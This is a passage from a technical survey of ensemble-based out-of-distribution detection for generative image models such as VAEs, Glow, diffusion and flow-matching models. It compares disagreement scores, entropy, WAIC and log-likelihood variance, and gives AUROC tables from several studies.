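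Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, explain that the usual formula only approximates this definition, and that its derivation needs strong assumptions. When they estimated the mean of a Gaussian from samples of a shifted one, the true effective sample size lay between 1/max(w) and 1/Σw², so the usual formula was too optimistic. The formula does have one exact meaning, which follows from expanding a square:

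$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(w_m - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}(x)} - \frac{1}{M}$$

For a fixed M, ranking inputs by the disagreement score is therefore the same as ranking them by how far their weights are from uniform.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato connect the score to active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from next. One strategy is to pick the example that would change the posterior most. An OOD detector can use the same quantity, on the grounds that an example that would change the posterior a lot must be unlike the training data. That inference can fail for rare in-distribution images, such as a photo of an unusual breed of dog, which may also change the posterior a lot.

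### How far the posterior moves

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old posterior to the updated one is a more direct measure of the change. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two posteriors, and averaging its logarithm over the old posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta|D)\,\|\,p(\theta|D,x)\big) = \log p(x|D) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|\theta)\big] \approx \log \bar p(x) - \bar l(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}v(x)$$

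The first approximation replaces expectations with averages over the members, and the second holds when the spread is small. The divergence is therefore the log of the averaged likelihood minus the mean log-likelihood. For the five members above, it is 1.2 nats, while half the variance is 1.8.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato prove that the divergence is smallest exactly when the disagreement score is largest, and largest when the score is smallest, provided every weight stays above some small positive minimum. Between these extremes, the two measures can rank inputs differently, because a member that gives x a very low likelihood adds a lot to the divergence but almost nothing to the sum of squared weights.

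### Entropy and standard deviation

Glazunov and Zarras added two scores. One is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, computed with divisor M − 1. The other is the entropy of the weights:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \log w_m$$

The entropy falls from log M, when all members agree, to 0, when one member has all the weight. A low entropy or a high standard deviation suggests an input is OOD.

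The entropy also measures how far the posterior moves, but in the other direction. Since M·w_m estimates the ratio of the updated posterior to the old one,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta|D,x)\,\|\,p(\theta|D)\big) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \log(M w_m) = \log M - H(x)$$

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives another effective number of members, the perplexity. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes the perplexity, 1/Σw² and 1/max(w) as members of one family that differ in how strongly the largest weights count. None of them accounts for similarity between the models in the ensemble. This matters for SGHMC, whose successive models resemble one another. If the best model has nine near-copies in the ensemble, the disagreement score will be about 10 when it should be close to 1.

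When the spread is well below one nat, the choice between these scores hardly matters, because all of them depend on the variance:

$$\mathrm{ESS}(x) \approx \frac{M}{1+v(x)}, \qquad H(x) \approx \log M - \tfrac{1}{2}v(x)$$

The effective sample size of an ensemble falls quickly as its members' log-likelihoods spread out. If the log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a very large ensemble of M members has an effective sample size of M·exp(−σ²). That is 37% of the members when σ is one nat and under 2% when σ is two nats.

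### When one member has all the weight

The table compares the scores on four inputs. A and B come from the earlier example. For the third input, each member's log-likelihood deviates from the mean by five times as much as it does for B. For the fourth, four members assign exactly the same log-likelihood and one assigns a value 100 nats lower.

| Input | Members' log-likelihoods | Disagreement score | Entropy | Divergence | Standard deviation |
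|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7200, −7203, −7198, −7201, −7198 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| B | −6100, −6160, −6040, −6120, −6080 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 58.4 | 44.7 |
| B, five times wider | −6100, −6400, −5800, −6200, −6000 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 298.4 | 223.6 |
| One low member | −7200 (four times), −7300 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 19.8 | 44.7 |

The disagreement score is 1.0 for both versions of B, although the members' spread differs by a factor of five. The standard deviation and the divergence do differ between the two versions. B and the last input have the same standard deviation, but the disagreement score rates the last input as fairly familiar because it ignores the member that assigns that input a low likelihood.

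If the best member leads the runner-up by g nats and the rest are far behind, the disagreement score is about 1 + 2e^−g. At a lead of 10 nats, this is 1.0001. Beyond about 37 nats, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, so all such inputs tie. The entropy can still rank these inputs because it approaches 0, and floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1.

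Even without rounding, the ranking then depends mainly on the gap between the two highest log-likelihoods, which is largely random. With 200 independent, normally distributed log-likelihoods, this gap averages about a third of the standard deviation and roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the spread is tens of nats and every OOD image has twice the standard deviation of every in-distribution image, ranking by the gap gives an AUROC of about 0.67, while the standard deviation computed from all 200 members separates the images almost perfectly.

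Converting the log-likelihoods to bits per dimension before computing the weights would make the weights nearly equal, which would prevent the collapse. But they would no longer be the weights given by Bayes' rule, and the result would not be an effective sample size.

### Results with sampled decoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested the disagreement score with convolutional VAEs on 5,000 in-distribution and 5,000 OOD images per experiment. In the hardest experiment, they trained on eight of FashionMNIST's ten classes and treated the other two as OOD. They averaged the results over five choices of the two classes.

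| Score (AUROC) | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Held-out FashionMNIST classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, encoder and decoder sampled | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Disagreement, shared encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Two-sided typicality rule | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |

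On FashionMNIST against MNIST, at a true-positive rate of 80%, the disagreement score with sampled encoders had a false-positive rate of 8%, compared with 80% for WAIC. Sampling the encoders helped slightly when the two datasets were very different and hurt slightly on the held-out classes. Every method was weak on those classes, which most closely resemble a new kind of object photographed in the usual way.

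The disagreement score differs from WAIC in two ways. It drops the mean log-likelihood, and it was computed with posterior samples from SGHMC, while WAIC used five separately trained VAEs. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, WAIC did much worse than the likelihood alone, which suggests that the five VAEs disagreed more about SVHN images, their training data, than about CIFAR-10 images. Dropping the mean would not have fixed that ensemble's scores, so at least part of the improvement probably came from how the members were made.

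The table also leaves out models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Unlike Nalisnick's group, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that the likelihood worked decently in this case and poorly for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. They reported only the results for models trained on SVHN.

### Both directions, three ways of sampling

Glazunov and Zarras filled this gap by training on each of the four datasets, drawing 200 decoders with each of three methods, and computing every score, including WAIC, from the same members. Each test used 5,120 images. The table gives the AUROCs for SGHMC and SWAG, which takes little compute and fits a Gaussian to the weights from one training run.

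| Members and score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | MNIST against FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHMC, averaged likelihood | 0.404 | 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.571 |
| SGHMC, WAIC | 0.558 | 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.622 |
| SGHMC, disagreement | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| SGHMC, entropy | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| SGHMC, standard deviation | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.947 |
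| SWAG, WAIC | 0.199 | 0.804 | 0.643 | 0.628 |
| SWAG, disagreement | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.733 | 0.776 |
| SWAG, entropy | 0.825 | 0.957 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| SWAG, standard deviation | 0.199 | 0.804 | 0.713 | 0.593 |

With the same SGHMC ensemble members, the standard deviation beat WAIC by 0.30 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Since WAIC with a very large λ ranks inputs exactly as the standard deviation does, the whole difference comes from the weight on the variance. Bayes by Backprop gave similar results, with the standard deviation scoring between 0.900 and 1.000 in all four tests. The order of the three scores (standard deviation, entropy, disagreement) is what we would expect if the weights often collapse onto a few members.

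Training on each of two datasets in turn, with the other as out-of-distribution data, shows whether a score depends on the training data. If it depended only on the image, swapping the datasets would reverse every comparison, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. The likelihood of a Glow comes close to this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with AUROCs of 0.088 and 0.983. The standard deviation of the log-likelihoods under SGHMC gives 0.925 and 0.947, a total of 1.87, so it must depend strongly on the training data.

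Under SWAG, the standard deviation fails this check on the grey images. Its AUROCs of 0.199 and 0.804 add up to about 1, which means that clothing got a larger standard deviation than digits about 80% of the time, whichever dataset the model was trained on. WAIC has the same two AUROCs, presumably because the variances were so large that the mean didn't affect the ranking.

The disagreement and entropy scores performed much better than the standard deviation with the same SWAG members, possibly because some of the 200 draws were poor models that gave clothing very low likelihoods. These models inflate the standard deviation but have almost no weight in the other two scores. Ignoring low likelihoods helps in this case, although it would hurt if the models that gave them were right.

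### A separate test with the opposite result

In *Bayesian Autoencoders*, Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021) tested the variance of the log-likelihood on the same four datasets. Their autoencoders compress an image to a code and reconstruct the image from the code, and the log-likelihood measures how close the reconstruction is to the original. They varied the weights with dropout, with Bayes by Backprop, or by training five members from different starting points. The table gives AUROCs for the five trained members under two assumptions about pixel values.

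| Pixel model and score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | MNIST against FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, mean | 0.230 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.440 |
| Bernoulli, variance | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.086 | 0.950 |
| Gaussian, mean | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.039 | 0.969 |
| Gaussian, variance | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.065 | 0.960 |

The variance worked in both directions on grey images but failed the two-direction check on colour images, with totals of 1.04 and 1.03. CIFAR-10 images had the larger variance whichever dataset the autoencoders were trained on. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the variance scored at most 0.211 across all the ways of varying the weights, while Glazunov and Zarras report 0.925.

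Yong and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 models had learned to copy their inputs. The models reconstructed house numbers almost as faithfully as familiar images, so no member had a basis for scoring them as unusual. Regularisation did not fix this. The two studies also differ in other ways that might matter. Glazunov and Zarras trained for 1,000 epochs rather than 20, used 70 hidden dimensions for CIFAR-10 rather than 100, and estimated the likelihood of the whole image under the generative model, which also accounts for how plausible the image's hidden vector is. Neither study varied these factors one at a time to measure their effect on the spread.

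The Bernoulli results also show that part of the original problem on grey images came from the pixel model. A Bernoulli likelihood treats each pixel's brightness as the probability of a white dot. Even a perfect prediction of a pixel with brightness x therefore has a log-likelihood of only x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is 0 for black or white and −0.69 for mid-grey. As a result, digits on a black background score well whatever the model has learned. With a Gaussian pixel model, a single autoencoder reached 0.978 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Glazunov and Zarras used a Bernoulli likelihood, so their improvement from 0.404 to 0.996 on that pair is partly due to a weak baseline.

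Yong and colleagues also question whether WAIC is needed, since its results usually fell between those of the mean and the variance. However, their formula averages the log-likelihood over pixels. If their code does the same, it divides the weight on the variance by 784 for grey images and 3,072 for colour ones. That would explain why their WAIC results on colour images are almost identical to those of the mean.

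Their results for ordinary VAEs raise a further doubt about whether the score reflects disagreement between members. The variance in those tests came from drawing 100 hidden vectors in a single model, yet it scored 0.982 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.948 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. The same estimation noise affects Bayesian VAEs, and it could be larger on unfamiliar images. Scoring each image repeatedly with one fixed member would measure this noise, but neither Bayesian VAE paper reports doing this.

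### Larger models and later tests

The VAEs in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The layer sizes Glazunov and Zarras list for colour images imply a decoder with about 0.6 million weights, most of them in one fully connected layer. Sampling from the posterior of such a small network is much easier than for a large image generator. Only the held-out clothing classes, where the AUROC was below 0.7, test finer distinctions, because the other OOD images came from entirely different datasets.

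Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, applied all three scores to classifiers, with 500 posterior samples each. The scores used the classifier's highest logit (its output for the predicted class before conversion to a probability) in place of a likelihood. They performed almost identically, at 0.981, 0.980 and 0.982 for MNIST against FashionMNIST and 0.968 for all three on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The small-spread formulas predict this, because dividing logits by their sum gives nearly equal weights when the logits are similar. This experiment does not replicate the results on generative models, since a classifier's logits do not estimate how probable an image is.

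The closest later test on a larger generative model is the flow-matching ensemble of Bomatter and colleagues, in which the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily. They did not report an AUROC for the variance alone, but the standard deviation ranks images in the same order as the variance, so it would have the same overlap. Flow matching needs no random hidden vectors to compute a likelihood, which removes one possible source of the signal in VAEs. The ensemble also had only five members, so noisy variance estimates could have hidden a moderate difference. One model took about six minutes to score 1,000 images, so repeating the test with 200 members would take about 20 GPU-hours for the same images, plus the time needed to produce the members.

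## Why members disagree or agree on an unfamiliar input

For models trained on CIFAR-10, the spread of log-likelihoods across an ensemble detected images of house numbers well with Glazunov and Zarras's VAEs but very badly with Yong and colleagues' autoencoders. An ensemble can flag an image this way only if the differences between its members affect the image's log-likelihood.

### Which differences between members matter

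Write θ_m for the weights of member m and θ̄ for the average weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of the log-likelihood of x with respect to the weights, computed at θ̄. Each entry of g(x) gives the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as one weight changes. If the members are close to θ̄, then

$$l_m(x) \approx l(x;\bar\theta) + g(x)^\top(\theta_m - \bar\theta), \qquad v(x) \approx g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$$

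where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights across members.

Suppose a model has two weights that are uncorrelated across the members, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. A familiar image whose log-likelihood has gradient (10, 0) with respect to these weights has a log-likelihood variance of 0.01 × 100 = 1. An unfamiliar image with gradient (1, 3) has a variance of about 36, although its gradient is shorter, because its log-likelihood depends on the second weight. If another unfamiliar image has the same gradient as the familiar one, its variance is also 1, so the variance does not distinguish the two.

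If the members are posterior samples, the training data determines which weights vary. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over samples y from the model. With n training images and an independent Gaussian prior of variance 1/τ on each weight, the posterior covariance is roughly

$$\Sigma \approx (nF + \tau I)^{-1}$$

Along a direction in which F has eigenvalue f, the members' variance is 1/(nf + τ). If moving the weights in that direction strongly affects the likelihood of familiar images, f is large and the members' weights stay close together. f is near zero if the move doesn't affect those images, and the weights then vary as widely as the prior allows. The members therefore give an OOD image widely different likelihoods if its likelihood depends on weights that the training images left undetermined.

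Ensembles of flows may have difficulty detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution because their members agree about them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows predict pixels mostly from their neighbours, and the weights that do this for photographs of animals also work for house numbers. Training on CIFAR-10 would determine those weights precisely, so the members could agree about both kinds of image.

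The length of the gradient matters too, and it can depend more on the image than on the training data. Take an autoencoder that reconstructs x as x̂ and assumes Gaussian pixel noise with variance s². Its log-likelihood is a constant minus |x − x̂|²/(2s²), so the gradient is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\, J^\top (x - \hat x)$$

where J holds the derivatives of x̂ with respect to the weights. If the reconstruction is perfect, the gradient is zero and, to first order, the members cannot disagree. This may be why Yong and colleagues' autoencoders, which had apparently learned to copy their inputs, disagreed so little about house numbers.

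The approximation suits members sampled around one solution, such as those from SWAG. Separately trained networks can be far apart in weight space even when they compute similar functions. A model with their average weights may be useless, so we can learn little about a deep ensemble from Σ.

### A Gaussian with an uncertain mean

One case has an exact answer. Let the model be a D-dimensional Gaussian with unit covariance and unknown mean μ, and choose coordinates in which the n training points average to zero. With a flat prior, the posterior for μ is N(0, I/n). Expanding the square in the log-density gives

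$$l(x;\mu) = c - \tfrac12|x|^2 + x^\top\mu - \tfrac12|\mu|^2$$

where c is a constant. Only the last two terms differ between members. The term xᵀμ has variance |x|²/n. The term |μ|²/2 is 1/(2n) times a sum of D squared standard normal variables, each with variance 2, so its variance is D/(2n²). The two terms are uncorrelated, because reversing the sign of μ reverses the first and leaves the second unchanged. Therefore

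$$v(x) = \frac{|x|^2}{n} + \frac{D}{2n^2}$$

The gradient at μ = 0 is x, so the first term is exactly gᵀΣg. The second is the part that the linear approximation misses. With D = 3,072, as for a 32×32 colour image, and n = 50,000, the values are:

| Point | Distance from origin | Log-density relative to a typical point | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | +1,536 | 0.0000006 |
| Half the typical distance | 27.7 | +1,152 | 0.015 |
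| Typical point | 55.4 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Twice the typical distance | 110.9 | −4,608 | 0.246 |

The members agree most at the origin, so the origin does better on both parts of the WAIC score, as in the jackknife simulation by Choi and colleagues. Jackknife members are closer together than posterior samples, which makes the variance penalty smaller but doesn't change its shape.

In this model, the variance reaches 2,290 only at a point about 10,700 from the origin. A variance that large would be enough to offset the higher average log-likelihood that the 2018 Glow model gave to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Uncertainty about a mean can't explain a large spread in log-likelihood on high-density images.

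Uncertainty about the scale behaves differently. Suppose the mean is known and the members differ only in the standard deviation, written e^s with a true value of s = 0. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to s is |x|² − D, and the posterior variance of s is about 1/(2Dn), so

$$v(x) \approx \frac{(|x|^2 - D)^2}{2Dn}$$

This variance is zero at the typical distance and grows in both directions, so here it measures how atypical an input is. It averages 1/n = 0.00002 on samples from the Gaussian and is 0.031 at the origin, about 1,500 times as much. Ranking by variance alone would therefore flag the origin, but WAIC would not, because a penalty of 0.031 is far too small to offset the origin's lead of 1,536 nats in log-likelihood.

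If the mean is uncertain too, the total variance is again smaller at the origin (about 0.031) than at a typical point (about 0.061). The members' disagreement about the scale is informative, but their disagreement about the 3,072 coordinates of the mean outweighs it.

### Distances in Glow's latent space

Choi and colleagues observed something similar in their Glows, where the vectors for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images had mean distances of 42 to 54 from the origin, short of the expected 55.4. The distances varied more from one Glow to another for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10, which Choi's group thought was why WAIC could flag both datasets. They suggested that the likelihoods of SVHN images might be very sensitive to a model's initial conditions and architectural settings.

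A vector at distance r from the origin contributes −r²/2 to the log-likelihood. Moving a house number's vector from distance 48 to 49 lowers this term by 48.5 nats. If the distance varied between Glows with a standard deviation of one unit and the determinant stayed the same, the log-likelihood would have a variance of about 2,300, enough to cancel the house numbers' average lead.

The determinant can offset much of this, though. If one Glow reaches the larger distance by stretching every dimension equally, its log-determinant rises by 3,072 × log(49/48) ≈ 63.3 nats, and the net change in log-likelihood is only about 15 nats. The variation in distances is evidence that the Glows treated house numbers differently, but we can't infer from it how much their likelihoods varied or why WAIC failed when other groups trained Glows.

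### Estimating the spread from one model

If the prior has little influence, Σ is approximately F⁻¹/n, and the variance becomes

$$v(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x)$$

The right-hand side requires only one trained model. Without the factor 1/n, it is the score statistic that C. R. Rao introduced in 1948. In the example of a Gaussian with an unknown mean, F is the identity matrix and the statistic is |x|².

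Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) base an OOD detector on this statistic in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. They start from a different intuition, which is that training shrinks the gradients of images like those in the training set, so an unfamiliar image should have a larger gradient.

Their Glow has about 44 million weights, and storing its full matrix F would take about 7,700 terabytes. The length of the whole gradient is a poor substitute, because gradients differ by orders of magnitude between layers and the largest would drown out the rest. The detector therefore treats each layer separately:

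1. Compute the gradient of the image's log-likelihood and take its squared length in each layer.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's value, using held-out in-distribution images.
3. For a new image, add up the log-densities of its values under these distributions. A low total marks the image as OOD.

This treats F within a layer as a multiple of the identity matrix. In the parts of F that Dauncey and colleagues examined, diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as off-diagonal ones. This only weakly supports ignoring the off-diagonal entries, because in a layer with thousands of weights, every row has thousands of them.

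The third step also differs from gᵀΣg by flagging unusually short gradients as well as unusually long ones. The detector can therefore catch OOD images on which an ensemble would agree closely.

Dauncey and colleagues compared their method with the two-sided typicality rule on every pairing of five datasets. For single images, it did better on 17 of 20 pairs with Glow and on 10 of 20 with diffusion models. The table gives AUROCs for the pairs that other studies have used most:

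| Trained on, tested on | Glow, gradients | Glow, typicality | Diffusion, gradients | Diffusion, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.875 | 0.860 | 0.557 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.988 | 0.874 | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.964 | 0.697 |

The gradients of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 clearly contain information about house numbers, even though the WAIC score of five Glows failed on house numbers in Morningstar and colleagues' test. The diffusion model's gradients contained much less of this information. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having 1,353 layers, compared with the diffusion model's 276. The diffusion results also use only one step of the likelihood bound, because the full calculation took about a minute per image.

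Two other groups independently developed detectors from Rao's statistic, using different approximations of F. Dauncey and colleagues do not claim an advantage over these detectors, and they did not compare their own method with an ensemble.

Unlike the likelihood itself, the gradient with respect to the weights and the variance between members have the advantage that they don't change when the data is re-encoded. Re-encoding adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the weights. Dauncey and colleagues prove that this leaves the gradient unchanged. The term is also the same for every member, so it cancels from the variance.

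Re-encoding an image can change its likelihood by more than the average gap between two datasets. When Dauncey's group converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the likelihoods shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 Glow was 1.07 bits per dimension. But re-encoding shifts every member's log-likelihood for a given image by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change. Le Lan and Dinh's objection that re-encoding can produce almost any ranking of densities therefore applies to WAIC, which includes the mean, but not to the variance alone.

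### How similar separately trained models are

Suppose each member's log-likelihood is the correct value plus an error b(x) that all members share and an error e_m(x) of its own. The variance measures only the individual errors. If all members rate house numbers 2,000 nats too high and differ by one nat, the ensemble will report almost no uncertainty. (Shared errors also limit what anyone can prove about ensembles.)

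Diffusion and flow-matching models turn out to have small individual errors on familiar data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of denoising networks on sets of faces with no images in common. A denoiser f(y) estimates the clean image behind a noisy image y, and its output gives the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

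$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) \approx \frac{f(y) - y}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Two networks with the same score at every noise level define the same density.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of face images. With up to 100 images each, the networks memorised their own sets and generated different faces from the same starting noise. With 100,000 images each, they generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble their training images. The researchers describe this as model variance falling to zero. Model bias, which they treat separately, is the distance between the true score and the scores such networks can learn, and it may remain large.

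They also demonstrated a bias of this kind. The networks remove noise by representing an image with wave-like patterns that follow its contours. When they trained the networks on artificial images for which those patterns are a poor choice, the networks still partly used the patterns. The members of an ensemble of such networks would share this error.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared models that differed in much more than their initial weights in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023). They trained seven kinds of diffusion model, including convolutional networks and transformers, on CIFAR-10. They then generated 10,000 images from each model, using the same set of starting noise samples for every model. They counted two images as a match if a copy-detection network rated their similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models matched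 on 70% of the images.

The tested VAEs did not show this agreement, but they may still have learned the same distribution, because rotating the hidden vectors of a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior changes which image each vector produces without changing the likelihood of any image.

In *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained two flow-matching models on disjoint halves of a set of celebrity faces. Faces that the two models generated from the same noise had an average similarity of 0.69 on a face-recognition measure, compared with 0.34 for unrelated pairs. In a longer paper, *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026), the same group tested which changes break this agreement. Latent flow-matching models generate a compressed representation, which a separately trained decoder turns into an image.

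| What differs between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.80 |
| Number of weights (about 20 times as many) | 0.81 |
| Architecture (transformer or convolutional) | 0.55 |
| Training faces (a different collection) | 0.58 |
| Random seed of the compression network | 0.32 |
| Unrelated pairs, for comparison | 0.37 |

The first row is closest to a deep ensemble, whose members differ only in random seed. Changing the architecture reduces similarity much more, which gives some support to ensembles that mix architectures, such as NADS. Replacing flow matching with score-based diffusion also produced completely different images from the same noise. As with the VAEs, the last kinds of change can alter which noise produces which image without changing the distribution.

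Briq and colleagues explain the agreement through the exact solution of the flow-matching problem. Training teaches a network the velocity at which a point x should move at time t, as noise at t = 0 becomes data at t = 1. The best possible velocity points from x towards a weighted average ā of the n training images a_1, …, a_n:

$$u(x,t) = \frac{\bar a(x,t) - x}{1-t}, \qquad \bar a(x,t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k(x,t)\, a_k$$

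The weights λ_k add up to 1 and are largest for the training images most likely to have produced x. The formula doesn't depend on the initial weights, so all members have the same target. This target also changes little when training images are removed. Briq and colleagues followed 1,000 starting points and deleted up to 90% of the training images at random. When a point's original destination was still available, the point ended up somewhere else in fewer than 3% of cases.

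The exact solution can only reproduce training images, so it assigns no probability to an image of a house number. A network that assigns such an image a high likelihood must differ from the exact solution. Members share that solution as their target, but this can explain their agreement about house numbers only if they also depart from it in the same way.

### From similar images to similar likelihoods

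Two flows can generate similar images but assign different log-likelihoods. A flow's likelihood depends on how much its mapping stretches space, and small differences in stretching add up over many dimensions. If two flows produce almost the same image but one stretches each of 3,072 dimensions by 1% more, their log-likelihoods differ by about 31 nats, which could be enough to affect a detector.

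In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2024) retrained diffusion models on random halves of the training data and measured the log-probability each model assigned to generated images. With enough training data, each image got nearly the same log-probability regardless of which half the model was trained on. Two models very rarely ranked a pair of images in opposite orders.

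That is encouraging for a detector, which needs a small spread on familiar images. But the models scored generated images, which resemble the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the spread would grow on OOD images.

Diffusion models trained separately on faces might disagree about the density of a house number. A diffusion model's density depends on its scores at all noise levels. Under heavy noise, a house number looks much like a face, and the training data determines the score for both. Under light noise they look different, and each network has to extrapolate to score the house number, so their scores might differ.

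The closest test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, a task that gives the networks inputs unlike those in training. Convolutional networks still agreed with each other, and so did transformers, but agreement between the two types fell noticeably. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar inputs may be a cause, although the method also uses the derivative of the score, which could itself differ between architectures. If the inputs are the cause, an ensemble with a single architecture could miss the disagreement that a detector needs. The overlapping variances in Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching ensemble would fit this explanation.

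### More data and larger models

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity to measure. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would collapse to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty would disappear for every input. OOD inputs would still exist, but epistemic uncertainty could not identify them.

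To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to features from an image classifier, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

The argument and the experiment concern classifiers, whose uncertainty is about which label to assign. Li and colleagues criticise generative models on different grounds, arguing that the density of x under the training distribution doesn't determine how likely x is to have come from another distribution. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA, and the flows that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

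More training data shrinks the posterior, but in the approximation gᵀF⁻¹g/n it divides every image's log-likelihood variance by the same factor, so the ranking of images and the AUROC of the variance alone stay the same. This weakens WAIC more, because its variance penalty shrinks while the mean log-likelihood does not. The variance doesn't shrink along parameter directions that the training data leaves undetermined, so an OOD image whose likelihood depends on such a direction stands out more as n grows.

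In-distribution data also constrains the density elsewhere only weakly. As in the earlier example of estimation error, a model can move a small share ε of its probability to a region without in-distribution images, and its log-likelihood over the whole training set of n images falls by only about nε nats. If ε is 1/n, the drop is about one nat, which is too small to rule the model out. Members can therefore give the region any probability from zero to roughly 1/n.

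For a region of volume V, this limits the log of the average density to at most about −log n − log V, but sets no lower limit. Ten times as much data lowers the upper limit by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is tiny compared with a lead of 2,290 nats. So if members agree about house numbers, the agreement must come mainly from their shared architecture and training. Collecting more photographs of animals would not by itself make them agree.

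Members may also disagree less as they get larger. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow, in architectures from simple networks to ResNets and Vision Transformers. He proposes that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member is in effect an average of K independent sub-models, the variance between members is 1/K of the variance between sub-models.

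If the same happens in generative models and K is the same for all images, the ranking by variance will again stay the same, but WAIC's penalty will shrink. Detection would get worse if the collapse were stronger on unfamiliar images, or if the remaining spread were smaller than the numerical error in the likelihoods. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large models into diverse sub-models. For generative models, this might provide ensemble members without training several large networks.

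## Ensembles of models without a cheap exact likelihood

Diffusion models and continuous flows usually estimate their log-likelihoods from random draws, as VAEs do, so estimation noise adds to the spread across their ensembles. Generative adversarial networks have no likelihood to compute, so an ensemble of them has to compare other outputs.

### Separating noise from disagreement

Suppose that member m scores an image x with fresh random draws each time. Its estimates $\hat l_m(x)$ have a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $n_m(x)$. With one evaluation per member, the law of total variance gives

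$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat l(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big[\mu_m(x)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[n_m(x)\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

Repeated evaluations separate the two terms:

1. Score the image R times with each of the M members, using fresh random draws each time.
2. Compute the variance of each member's R estimates and average it over the members. This estimates the noise.
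3. Average each member's R estimates, then compute the variance of the M averages with divisor M − 1. Its expected value is the disagreement plus the noise divided by R.
4. Subtract the noise divided by R.

In this example, the members disagree equally about two images, but the noise is larger on one of them:

| Variance, in squared nats | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| True disagreement | 4 | 4 |
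| Noise in one evaluation | 9 | 36 |
| Expected spread, one evaluation per member | 13 | 40 |
| Expected spread, 16 evaluations averaged | 4.6 | 6.3 |

With one evaluation per member, the members' estimates seem to differ three times as much for the unfamiliar image as for the familiar one. A detector could use this noise without an ensemble, which may be what happened with the single VAEs that Yong and colleagues tested.

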